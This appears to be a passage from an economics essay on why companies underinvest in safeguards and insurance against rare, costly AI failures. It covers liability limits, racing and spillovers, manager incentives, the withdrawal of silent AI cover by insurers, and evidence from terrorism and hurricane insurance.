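The comparison shows how quickly a rich company can become judgment-proof, although courts do not set damages this way. A developer with $400 billion in assets could pay about 3% of $13 trillion. If a safeguard halved a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of such a disaster, the developer should be willing to pay up to $200 million a year for it, but the safeguard would be worth $6.5 billion a year to society. So Trout seems right about disasters costing tens of billions of dollars, but wrong about the mass-casualty disasters that worry many experts most. A wealthy parent company might also move its riskiest work to a small subsidiary, which could prevent victims from collecting damages from the parent.

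A company that can afford to pay for the harm it causes may still escape liability. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who cannot pay from "disappearing defendants", whom the law fails to catch. Trout expects this problem when many AI agents interact and cause harm together, because victims would struggle to prove which developer was responsible. If q is the chance that a court holds the firm liable after an accident, the firm minimizes x + q × p(x) × min(L, A). Even a bank with $1 billion would refuse the $200,000 monitor if q were below 80%. Better records of what the bank's agents did might help, but more assets would not.

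### Racing, copying and shared reputation

Unsafe products can lose customers to competitors. A chatbot that invents facts annoys its users, for example, and a developer that solves the problem will win business from the others. Trout therefore expects competing developers to spend heavily on preventing frequent failures that hurt their own customers. He expects them to spend much less on preventing rare disasters that hurt outsiders, because customers can't see when that prevention has worked, so it doesn't increase sales.

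The race also gives developers more to lose by delaying. In March 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, roughly 75 times its previous year's revenue, evidently hoping it would dominate an enormous market. A developer that spends a month testing for dangerous capabilities might fall behind a rival. As signs of neglect, Trout cites reports that leading developers rushed such tests or ran them after releasing a model, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

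This evidence does not show why the developers behaved as they did. Managers who thought the danger was negligible would also rush the tests, and the survey measures what researchers want, not why companies fall short of it. But the industry's leaders do not describe the danger as negligible. Trout cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization. Someone who believes that estimate is not treating the risk as zero. Public statements may differ from private beliefs, but these statements fit an incentive problem better than threshold neglect.

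Another problem is that rivals can often copy safety research. Suppose a $2 million project would show ten developers how to cut their expected losses by $500,000 each. Together they would gain $5 million, but no developer would gain enough to justify funding the project alone. Economists call these benefits to other firms spillovers. Strong competition can make the problem worse, because each firm has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of research.

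Trout argues that AI safety is especially exposed to this because much of it is basic research whose main product is ideas. Evidence from other industries is mixed. Farber and Martin (1986) found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, as the theory would suggest, but later work contradicted that finding. The theory also applies better to new methods than to a monitor that protects one bank's accounts, since nobody else gains much from such a monitor.

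Developers also share a reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. If an AI disaster would cost each of ten developers $10 billion in lost business, the developer responsible would lose only $10 billion of the $100 billion total, so it would have too little reason to prevent the disaster.

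That $10 billion is still a reason for care, regardless of what any court does. American nuclear companies recognized that they were "hostages of each other" and began policing one another's safety only after Three Mile Island, although the shared danger had existed for years.

### Government rescue and managers who leave

A firm may also expect the government to absorb part of its losses, which weakens its incentive in the same way as a low chance of liability. A bank that expected public money to cover half of its $500 million loss would value the monitor at $125,000 a year. Researchers call this charity hazard. Trout says it requires a disaster large enough to force the government to act and an industry too important to abandon. He thinks AI already meets the first condition and increasingly meets the second.

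Help could be a bailout, a cheap loan, emergency services or payments to victims. But in Trout's own check of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the companies received little charity. They relied on the government's emergency response, though they may have repaid the cost. If a government would respond to an AI disaster by shutting down the industry, developers have more reason to be careful, so anyone who expects a severe backlash should worry less about charity hazard.

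Managers can have poor incentives even when their company's incentives are sound. The sociologist John Downer, whom Trout quotes, observes that managers stay in their jobs for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter. Over a five-year term, the bank's manager faces about a 0.5% chance of a disaster.

On average, the monitor saves more than it costs in every year of operation, so a short term does not by itself make it a bad purchase. But managers share in the savings from skipping it and bear hardly any of the loss, which makes them in effect judgment-proof, however rich the bank is. Suppose a manager receives 1% of profits as a bonus, and a disaster would cost the manager a job worth $1 million. Skipping the monitor adds $2,000 a year to the bonus and raises the expected personal loss by only $500.

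Of these distortions, this one applies most widely, because it affects even losses that fall entirely on the company. Trout reports that many sociologists have found managers resisting safety spending when it conflicts with profits. As he says, that doesn't prove the managers were wrong, since some safety spending is wasteful.

### How large the gap could be

The economist Charles Jones has estimated how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical American who divides income between consumption and safety. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

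s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts with values that he considers low: 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V. These give 1.8%, so a society should spend close to 2% of its income.

In the full model, effectiveness depends on how much people already spend. Jones's main case has these assumptions:

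- AI brings a one-time extinction risk of 1% within ten years.
- Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the part that spending can remove.
- A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

In Jones's main case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk every year for the decade. Halving the initial risk lowers this to 8.3%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1%. In about a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. If the starting risk is 0.1% and everything else matches the main case, society should spend nothing.

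By a rough estimate from these figures, a developer has much less private interest in reducing the risk than the public does. Suppose a company worth $300 billion could halve the 1% risk by itself. That would be worth $1.5 billion to its owners, counting only their financial stake. Including the lives of 10,000 owners and employees at $10 million each would raise the total to $2 billion. Under Jones's assumptions, the American public should value the same reduction at about 60% of a year's GDP, or over $18 trillion, which is roughly 9,000 times as much.

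In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones put 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and said the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He called the labs' race a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab keeps going because it thinks that the danger will exist whether or not it slows down, and that it may be safer than the others. But a lab's belief that it may be safer could easily be overconfidence.

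Jones's model contains no companies, and one person pays for safety and receives all the benefit. Economists can use it to estimate how much society should spend, but not to explain why private spending falls short. Jones adds in his conclusion that the labs' actions have "huge externalities", meaning effects on people outside the labs. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari asked what those externalities are and whether private decisions are inefficient. He also doubted the comparison with Covid-19 that Jones uses to motivate the estimate, because Covid-19 deaths could be counted and the cost of fighting the disease was clearer. The expert surveys behind the 1% figure may suffer from framing effects and overconfidence.

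Lashkari put total investment in AI at about 1% of American GDP. Spending another 1% on safety would therefore be an enormous change, and it is unclear whether researchers could use so much money well. But the case for spending more does not depend on Jones's model. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis to reach a similar conclusion about government spending on catastrophic risks in general.

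### Telling bad incentives from neglect

If bad incentives explain the shortfall, better information should change little. The $100 million bank refuses the monitor when the estimated chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. It would still refuse if a careful new study doubled the estimate to 1 in 500, because it would buy only if the chance exceeded 1 in 250. Managers who ignore any risk below 1 in 500 could react very differently to the same study, because they would consider the risk for the first time.

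Changes in liability should have the opposite pattern. Managers who treat the chance of a disaster as zero have no reason to care how much they would owe after one. But for a bank with $1 billion and accurate beliefs, the monitor's value would double to $500,000 a year if the law made the bank pay for the further $500 million of harm to outsiders. The $100 million bank would not respond, because it already could not pay the existing damages. Lawmakers would need another tool for such firms, such as the two that *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines.

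Penalties affect some polluters. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, found that one additional fine for water pollution cut violations across the state by about two-thirds. Most of the firms that improved had presumably not paid that fine, so it worked partly by making them believe the regulator was serious. Regulators can also catch ordinary pollution repeatedly, while an AI developer might operate for decades without causing the disaster it would be liable for.

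A sharper test would compare how well one company guards against two equally rare and equally large losses, one that it would bear and one that outsiders would bear. If the cause is threshold neglect, meaning that managers ignore risks they consider too unlikely to matter, the company should guard against neither. If the cause is that outsiders bear the loss, the company should protect its own data and money well but neglect harm to others. Managers' bonuses could also lead the company to neglect both, so researchers would need to know how it pays its managers.

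Managers at the $100 million bank have no reason to find out the odds, so asking whether they know them would not show whether incentives or misjudgment explains the shortfall.

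## The view that adequate cover cannot be bought

A bank might understand the risk, have the money to pay for any failure, and still be uninsured because nobody will sell it enough cover at a price worth paying. If most firms are in this position, the shortage comes from insurers, and buyers' psychology explains little of it.

### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers collect premiums from many clients and expect only a few of them to suffer a loss in any year. In their July 2026 study, Trout and colleagues list conditions that make a risk easier to insure:

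- Many clients face similar risks, and their losses are independent.
- Losses are accidental.
- The time, place, amount and cause of a loss are clear.
- Someone can calculate the chance of a loss.
- Clients can afford the premium.

Severe AI failures would usually be accidental, as insurable losses should be, but they meet the other criteria for insurability poorly. When a market has no record of losses, insurers often start by offering a little cover and raise the limits as claims come in. That may not work for AI, because claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then clients are running different AI systems.

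The cause of a loss may also be unclear. An AI agent can fail without crashing and go on producing plausible but wrong results. Without detailed logs, an insurer often cannot tell whether the fault lay in the underlying model or in how the client set it up.

Firms also differ widely in how carefully they use AI, and outsiders struggle to tell which ones are careful. An insurer that charges everyone the same price will overcharge the careful firms. If those firms drop out, the insurer has to raise the price for the careless ones that remain. Economists call this adverse selection.

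The most serious obstacle is that one fault could hit many clients at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 banks, each with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of losing $500 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about one a year, and the chance of more than five in a year is below 1 in 1,000. To be able to pay for five, it needs premiums to cover the expected one and about $2 billion of its own capital to cover the other four. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that capital at risk, this adds $100,000 to each bank's expected loss of $500,000. The premium is then about $600,000 before the insurer's running costs, which the bank with $1 billion should accept, since it would pay up to $693,000.

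Now suppose all 1,000 banks run the same model and always fail together. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs almost $500 billion of capital to pay the claims. The premium rises to about $25.5 million, which no bank should pay.

Real firms fall between these extremes. Three companies supply the models behind most deployments, so one faulty update could reach thousands of clients. Trout and colleagues note that most application developers keep a backup from another provider, which makes a simultaneous failure less likely. But a backup helps most when a model stops working, and would not recover money that a bank's AI agents had already sent to the wrong accounts. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones.

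### What an insurer charges when it doesn't know the odds

Suppose an insurer thinks the bank's yearly chance of disaster is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200. The expected loss is then between $100,000 and $2.5 million. An insurer that prices on the worst case charges $2.5 million, five times the expected loss at 1 in 1,000. The bank with $1 billion should accept only if it believes the chance is at least 1 in 277. Even if the insurer averaged its two extreme probabilities, it would charge $1.3 million, almost twice the most the bank should pay at 1 in 1,000.

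The insurer is right to be cautious, because the winner's curse applies here too. The bank will choose the cheapest quote, which probably comes from the insurer that most underestimated the risk. The bank is also right to refuse, because the policy costs more than it is worth by the expected-utility benchmark. So the two sides can fail to agree without either ignoring the risk or making a mistake.

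Insurers have sometimes priced new technology well with very little data. Trout and colleagues report that early nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran. A government report from the same period estimated 1 in 20,000, but a later study found the insurers' figure roughly right. The insurers employed engineers and inspected plants, and Trout and colleagues recommend similar technical tests for AI. However, an inspection probably stays useful longer at a nuclear plant than at a firm whose AI supplier replaces its model several times a year.

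### How insurers are withdrawing silent cover

Many firms have had some AI cover without asking for it. A policy that neither names nor excludes AI may still cover a loss that AI caused. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from silent cover, which insurers had not priced.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from their liability policies. Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, Verisk introduced three optional forms that exclude losses arising from generative AI, as the insurance agents' association Big “I” describes in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote its own, broader exclusion.

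| Exclusion | Policies it applies to | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability | Any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI |

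Verisk's definition covers systems that learn from data and can create content or responses. Berkley's covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, according to *“A-Eye” on Coverage* by the law firm Jones Day. Read literally, Berkley's definition includes the software a bank has used for years to detect fraud.

The Verisk forms would probably make little difference to the bank in the example. Its customers would lose money, but nobody would be hurt and no property would be damaged, so general liability insurance would be unlikely to pay anyway. Errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services, would be more likely to pay, but Berkley's exclusion would remove that cover.

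Insurers can also reduce cover without adding an obvious exclusion. Another law firm's analysis, Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, describes insurers narrowing definitions and revising the main policy wording, so a client may discover the gap only when it makes a claim. Insurers' reasons match the difficulties above: AI systems are opaque, their losses are hard to model, and the harm could be very widespread. Fenwick finds that cyber insurance is still the most stable source of AI cover, but it was never designed for every kind of AI loss.

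### Forms filed and forms in use

Insurers usually have to file a new policy form with state regulators before using it, and they may never use the form. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* explains that insurers often file forms just to have them available, then apply them only to clients that seem especially risky. A count of filings can therefore greatly overstate how much cover has disappeared.

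The same article summarizes research by Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, on more than 40,000 forms filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026. Regulators had approved over 41% of the generative AI exclusions and rejected fewer than 1%. Trout and colleagues give an approval rate of over 80%, possibly because they counted a different set of forms. By either figure, regulators are doing little to stop insurers from excluding AI.

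Seven insurers made over 60% of the filings, so the movement was narrower than the totals suggest. But about 40% of the AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay when a loss exceeds the limit of a firm's ordinary policy. A firm could therefore keep its cover for small AI mistakes but lose the cover that matters most for a $500 million failure.

Before the Verisk forms took effect, a co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. Testudo stood to gain if they did. In July 2026, Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, still didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Carrier Management. Alana McMullin, a lawyer, told the magazine that insurers might hesitate because broad exclusions could drive clients to competitors, and because some insurers might prefer to cover AI for an extra premium.

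Later reports show that some forms are in use. Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 generative AI exclusion records were in force in August. A month later, Rosanes wrote in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) that the standard exclusion had reached thousands of general liability policies. A few thousand policies would cover only a small share of businesses in a country with millions of them. But the total could be much larger if one record can represent a form that an insurer attaches to many policies.

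According to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, the exclusions were also spreading through errors and omissions policies by November, and most clients had not checked their cover. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are instead adding wording that expressly covers AI, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

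Nobody yet knows how much cover the exclusions will remove in practice. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects legal fights over them. Jones Day, which advises policyholders, says that courts traditionally interpret exclusions narrowly and in favor of cover, and that many existing policies still cover AI losses. The evidence so far shows that cover is shrinking, especially for large losses, but not that most firms have lost it.

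### Policies that name AI

Some insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Testudo's policy, for example, covers claims that a client's AI infringed copyright, disclosed private data, caused an injury or gave someone false information that cost them money. Trout and colleagues report limits of up to $50 million on policies designed for AI, and describe these policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow. A $50 million policy would pay for a tenth of the bank's loss. Rosanes also found no state-licensed ("admitted") insurers offering a replacement for the excluded cover.

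Trout and colleagues cite a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, in which over 90% of business leaders said they needed insurance tailored to generative AI. More than two-thirds were willing to pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. In a separate survey, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions.

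These answers suggest that most business leaders do not treat AI risk as zero. But the questions were about AI risks in general, and someone who worries about a chatbot's mistakes may never have considered a catastrophe. Leaders who want a policy may also be unwilling to pay what it costs. If a bank now spends $1 million a year on insurance, a 10% increase would add $100,000, a fifth of the expected loss from its AI agents.

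Few firms seem to have bought the new policies. Fenwick says that companies have not yet widely adopted them. Erin Kenneally, whose company provides insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that most companies have no AI-specific policy. We should expect low take-up if the policies are scarce and expensive, but also if buyers neglect the risk. Insurers' records of declined quotes would help distinguish these explanations, because clients that refuse a price close to the expected loss are probably not held back by a shortage of supply.

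The July 2026 study also has commercial interests behind it. Trout and three of his 36 co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, ten other co-authors work for insurers or insurance brokers, and one each works for Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of them would benefit if readers believed that demand was strong and the market could grow, so the study's survey of buyers deserves more caution than its account of why AI is hard to insure. The authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in the study.

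The study predicts that large companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. But it also reports that cyber insurance, after decades of growth, pays for only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses, and that even insured firms recover just 28% of their losses in the average breach.

### What AI developers can buy

Companies that build AI have fewer choices than those that use it. Testudo said it would not initially insure developers, or firms that sell generative AI as a service, because technology errors and omissions policies already covered them. Yet Fenwick reports that some insurers have stopped covering harm from AI outputs under those policies. A developer could therefore lose that cover and be unable to buy Testudo's instead.

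A company can respond by setting up a captive, an insurer it owns that covers only its owner or related companies. Fenwick says that companies in general are increasingly considering captives for AI risks, but this does not show that any AI developer has one. A captive is mostly a way to organize self-insurance, because the loss stays with the owner unless the captive buys cover from someone else. If the bank paid its expected loss of $500,000 into a captive every year, and the money earned no interest, it would need 1,000 years to save $500 million.

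Trout and colleagues propose that the leading developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters, which would give them all a reason to check one another's safety. But there are few leading developers, and they use similar methods, so one flaw could affect several members in the same year.

These arrangements do not show how much cover any developer has now. The largest developers could probably pay for a $20 billion disaster themselves, as Trout's earlier calculation showed, so a lack of insurance would matter more to smaller ones.

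### Insurers can misjudge rare risks too

Insurers have a mixed record of judging risks, so a missing policy is not always good evidence that a risk is uninsurable. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of the Lloyd's insurance market in which nearly half of respondents, almost all of them underwriters, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

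The two surveys asked different people different questions, and a firm can manage AI adequately without a mature system for agents. Underwriters may also have chosen unusually careful clients, although according to the study, this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the underwriters are overconfident, some may be charging too little for AI risks, the opposite of what an insurer does when it prices on the worst case.

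Terrorism is a clearer case. In 1993, a bomb at the World Trade Center in New York killed six people and caused $725 million in insured damage. *Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2008) reports that insurers neither excluded terrorism afterwards nor charged for covering it. Insurers considered such losses so improbable that they never calculated a rate. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owns large insurers, later admitted that the industry had "received no additional premium" for the cover.

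The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost nearly 150 insurers and reinsurers about $32.5 billion. Reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurers, bore most of that loss and left the market. By early 2002, 45 states allowed insurers to exclude terrorism from corporate policies, and the little cover that remained was very expensive. Airlines and builders could no longer meet their lenders' insurance requirements, which grounded flights and halted major construction projects. A year after the attacks, American businesses were still largely uninsured against terrorism. At the end of 2002, Congress passed a law to revive the market.

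Before 2001, insurers seem to have shown threshold neglect, because they charged nothing for terrorism risk even after a serious attack. Their withdrawal after the 2001 attacks is easier to defend. The attacks had used up much of the industry's capital and shown that terrorists could cause far larger losses than insurers had imagined, so an insurer could reasonably stop selling cover until it had a better estimate of the risk.

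While insurers neglected the risk of terrorism, their policies covered it at no extra charge, and cover became scarce only when they noticed the risk. Silent AI cover has worked in much the same way, except that insurers have started to exclude AI before a catastrophe instead of after one. Their caution may be justified, but the terrorism case shows that a shortage of cover can result from insurers' own earlier neglect.

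### Safeguards do not need an insurer

A shortage of insurance cannot explain why the bank refuses the $200,000 monitor, because the bank can buy the monitor without asking an underwriter. An uninsured bank has more reason to buy it, since the bank would bear the whole loss itself.

Full insurance could even make the monitor a bad purchase. Suppose the bank could buy complete cover for $600,000 a year. The insurer would pay for any disaster, so the bank would gain from the monitor only through a lower premium, and would need a discount of at least a third to recover the monitor's cost. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, which would not be enough. Nuclear insurers have adjusted premiums by up to about 40% after safety inspections, and a discount of that size would cover the cost.

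Insurers can also help by finding out which safeguards work. In 1894, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to study the fire risks of electrical equipment, and it went on to test and certify products. If no insurer has a stake in AI failures, nobody may do the same for AI, and firms may lack safeguards that would have been worth buying. But the bank already knows what the monitor does and how much it costs.

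## The view that large firms do not make the household's mistake

Going without insurance can be a mistake for a household but sensible for a large company. A homeowner without flood insurance can lose most of their wealth in one night, while the owners of a big company usually face much less risk. A large bank could therefore be right both to buy the $200,000 monitor and to turn down every insurance policy.

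### Why shareholders may not want the company to insure

Suppose an investor splits $100,000 equally among 200 companies, one of which is a bank worth $10 billion. If AI agents cost the bank $500 million, its shares should fall by about 5%, and the investor loses $25. Insuring against that loss does almost nothing for this investor. Even if AI failures at different banks are independent, full cover would cost the bank $600,000 a year, which is $100,000 more than it could expect to get back.

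In 1982, the economists David Mayers and Clifford Smith argued that risk aversion cannot explain why a company with many shareholders buys insurance, because its shareholders and bondholders can already spread their risks (Seigfreid, *Synopsis Mayers and Smith*). Yet commercial policies brought in 45.8% of insurers' net premiums in 2013.

British Petroleum (BP) took the argument unusually far. Most large companies insured against big losses and paid for small ones themselves. In the early 1990s BP decided to do the reverse. *Corporate Insurance Strategy* (Doherty and Smith, 2020) sets out its reasons. BP bought insurance mainly for smaller losses, because insurers were better at assessing those risks and handling the claims. It kept the largest losses because its shareholders could diversify and insurers had little capacity to cover losses of that size. Insurers would also have raised BP's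 later premiums to recover what they had paid out, so BP would eventually have borne the loss itself.

*Lee Coppack discusses BP's approach to risk and insurance* reports that about ten years later, BP was buying only the insurance that laws or contracts required, although several possible losses exceeded $1 billion. BP's insurance manager, Chris Perrott, saw no point in passing a risk to a company "smaller than we are". No other energy company had gone quite so far, but Shell says that it and other large oil companies self-insure most of their risk, holding their own capital against losses.

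BP's insurance purchases in the 1990s look a lot like those of the urn players, who insured against likely, small losses but not rare, large ones. An outsider who saw only the policies could not tell whether a company had thought carefully about a catastrophe or never considered it.

### Why large firms buy insurance at all

One reason for a company to insure is that bankruptcy adds costs, such as legal fees, to the loss that caused it. A company should buy insurance if the policy lowers its expected bankruptcy costs by more than the insurer's markup. These costs grow more slowly than the company does, so a small firm has more reason to insure, relative to its size, than a large one.

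A company may also run short of cash after a disaster. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1993) argue in *Risk Management* that outside money usually costs more than a company's own, so insurance or another hedge can be valuable if it leaves enough cash for good investments. Suppose the $500 million loss would also force the bank to abandon projects that would have earned $120 million above their cost. That raises the expected yearly loss from $500,000 to $620,000, so a premium of $600,000 is now worth paying, even for a bank that considers only its average loss.

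Managers also have personal reasons to buy insurance. They cannot spread their careers across many companies as investors spread their money, and whoever decided not to insure is easy to blame for an uninsured disaster. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues cite research from 1979 suggesting that risk managers may buy somewhat too much insurance for this reason. Companies buy other insurance because they have little choice. Nearly every American state requires employers to insure against workplace injuries, and bondholders and lenders often require cover before they will provide money. Insurance can also lower a company's taxes, and some companies mainly want the insurer to process claims or monitor their managers.

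These reasons apply unevenly across the AI industry. Alphabet could pay for a $500 million failure and carry on investing. A startup that has to raise money every year or two could not, and its founders probably have most of their wealth in the company. By this theory the startup should be keen to insure, so the large-firm argument is not a good reason for it to go without cover it could have bought at a reasonable price.

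Diversification also protects investors only if the companies' losses are independent of each other. If all 200 companies ran the same faulty model and each lost 5% of its value, the investor would lose $5,000 instead of $25. Shareholders would then have more reason to worry than the standard theory implies, though affordable cover would be no easier to find.

More importantly, the theory justifies only the decision not to insure. A shareholder who cares about averages should want the bank to buy the monitor, which costs $200,000 a year and saves $250,000. A company can have a well-reasoned insurance policy and still have safety problems, as BP did. Coppack reports that BP was fined £1 million in 2002 after three potentially dangerous incidents at its Grangemouth site in Scotland. In December 2003, an Alaskan regulator said it would fine BP $2.53 million for lax monitoring that caused an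 explosion.

BP's captive later lost $590 million in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP then more than doubled the captive's maximum payout for a single event, according to Insurance Insider's *BP doubles captive loss limit after $590mn Deepwater hit*. BP may have learned from the spill how large a loss could be, but a company that had judged the risk correctly beforehand would have had less to change.

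### What large firms did about terrorism

Michel-Kerjan and colleagues offer the best evidence that companies treat rare disasters differently from households. They obtained the 2007 insurance records of 1,808 large American companies from the broker Marsh & McLennan. Since late 2002, the law had required insurers to offer terrorism cover to their business clients, who could refuse it. Of these companies, 1,064 (59%) had bought it. The share ranged from 17% of mining companies (3 of 18) to 78% of real estate companies.

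The researchers also estimated how strongly companies respond to price. A price elasticity of −0.2 means that when the price rises 10%, customers buy 2% less. Companies negotiate the price and the amount of cover together, so the researchers used differences in the insurers' finances to isolate the effect of price. For comparison, they cite a 2004 study of homeowners by Grace, Klein and Kleindorfer.

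| Buyer and type of cover | Price elasticity |
|---|---|
| Large companies, terrorism | −0.11 to −0.25 |
| Large companies, property | −0.19 to −0.36 |
| Homeowners, hurricanes | −1.9 |
| Homeowners, other losses | −0.4 |

In the 2011 version of the study, Michel-Kerjan and colleagues argued that if managers were as optimistic about disasters as many homeowners are, they would buy catastrophe cover only when it was cheap, and their demand would respond strongly to price. Unlike homeowners, companies did not fit that pattern. Companies also seemed to treat self-insurance as a substitute for buying cover. Those better able to meet their long-term debts bought slightly less terrorism cover, and larger companies insured a smaller share of their assets against both kinds of loss.

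The published elasticities for companies are probably too close to zero. The researchers measured cover as a share of a company's insured assets, and their estimates give the change in that share. The share averaged 35% for terrorism and 44% for property. Dividing the estimates by these averages gives elasticities of roughly −0.3 to −0.7 for terrorism and −0.4 to −0.8 for property. Companies still respond much less to price than homeowners buying hurricane cover. But the claim that they respond less for terrorism than for property looks doubtful, and one of the study's methods gives the opposite result.

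A bigger problem is that the estimates come from only 141 to 193 companies, all of which had already bought both kinds of cover. A manager who treats an attack as impossible won't buy terrorism insurance at any price, so would not be in that group. The elasticities are therefore some evidence about optimism among buyers, but almost none about threshold neglect. The 41% without terrorism cover might be confident self-insurers like BP, or they might never have thought about it. The researchers also had no direct measures of managers' incentives, such as their shareholdings, so they could not test whether fear of blame drove the purchases.

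The timing matters even more for AI, because a firm facing an AI failure with no precedent is in the position firms were in before September 2001, when insurers had not even calculated a price for terrorism risk. By 2007, however, every manager in the sample could remember a famous attack and had an insurer that was legally obliged to offer cover. Free government reinsurance above each insurer's deductible helped keep the price down to about 63 cents per $1,000 of cover, an eighth of the price of property insurance.

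Location may also have mattered. Companies in the New York area insured about 21 percentage points more of their assets against terrorism than similar companies in the central Midwest did. For property losses, the gap was about 10 points. New York is a more likely target, so this could be good judgment. But managers there would also have remembered the attacks more vividly, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

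### What managers did after a hurricane nearby

A study of hurricanes can separate memory from risk, because a hurricane in one county gives no information about the chance of another one next year. *Do managers overreact to salient risks?* (Dessaint and Matray, 2017) used quarterly accounts for 11,948 American companies to examine 15 hurricanes between 1989 and 2008, each of which caused over $5 billion in damage. For each damaged county, the study identified the five nearest undamaged counties and compared companies headquartered in those five with companies farther away.

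The researchers looked at cash because companies often keep it as self-insurance. Before a hurricane, the two groups held similar amounts. Afterwards, the nearby companies held more, and the difference peaked two quarters after the storm at 1.16% of total assets, or about $15 million for the average company. The difference then shrank, and after two years the researchers could no longer detect it. During the same period, nearby companies became more likely to mention hurricane risk in their official filings.

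The availability heuristic would produce this pattern, because people who judge a risk by how easily they can recall an example will overestimate it after a storm and then gradually forget. Companies also responded less to repeated storms. They raised their cash by about 2% of assets the first time a hurricane struck nearby, by slightly less the second time, and by almost nothing from the third time on.

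Dessaint and Matray tested several explanations in which managers made no mistake. A nearby disaster might bring a company more business or make local conditions more uncertain, but sales did not rise and investment did not fall. Such effects should also recur with every storm. In another test, American companies in earthquake zones raised their cash after violent earthquakes in other countries, which could hardly have affected the local economy. If managers were simply learning about a risk they had overlooked, they should have kept most of the extra cash for many years.

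The size of the mistake is harder to judge. A hurricane cost the average company in its path about $14 million in market value, and the researchers put the chance of a strike on a nearby company at 6% to 9%. The expected loss is $0.8 million to $1.3 million, far below the $15 million of extra cash, but comparing the two exaggerates the error because the company still owns the cash. If the cash earned 3 percentage points less than the company's other investments, holding it would cost $450,000 a year. Share prices are better evidence of waste, because investors valued the nearby companies' extra cash less after a storm.

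The change in cash over time is stronger evidence than the amount, because the risk was the same before the storm, six months after it and two years after it. No single view of that risk can justify all three levels of cash. Dessaint and Matray note that companies exposed to hurricanes did not usually hold more cash than others unless the risk exceeded about 10% to 15%. That is consistent with neglect of smaller risks, although the cost of adjusting reserves might also explain it.

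Their results still give the large-firm view some support, because large companies reacted less than small and medium-sized ones. The researchers attribute this to easier credit, less dependence on one area, and more collective decision-making. They measured the last of these by counting how often the word "committee" appeared in a company's filings. Half of their observations came from companies with less than $95 million in assets, so the average result applies better to a small AI deployer than to Microsoft.

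The test would be harder to run on AI. An AI disaster at one company would be evidence of the risk at others, especially if they used the same model, so spending more afterwards could be rational. If spending later fell while the risk stayed the same, that would suggest the companies were making the same mistake as households that drop flood insurance after a few years without a flood.

### What executives told interviewers

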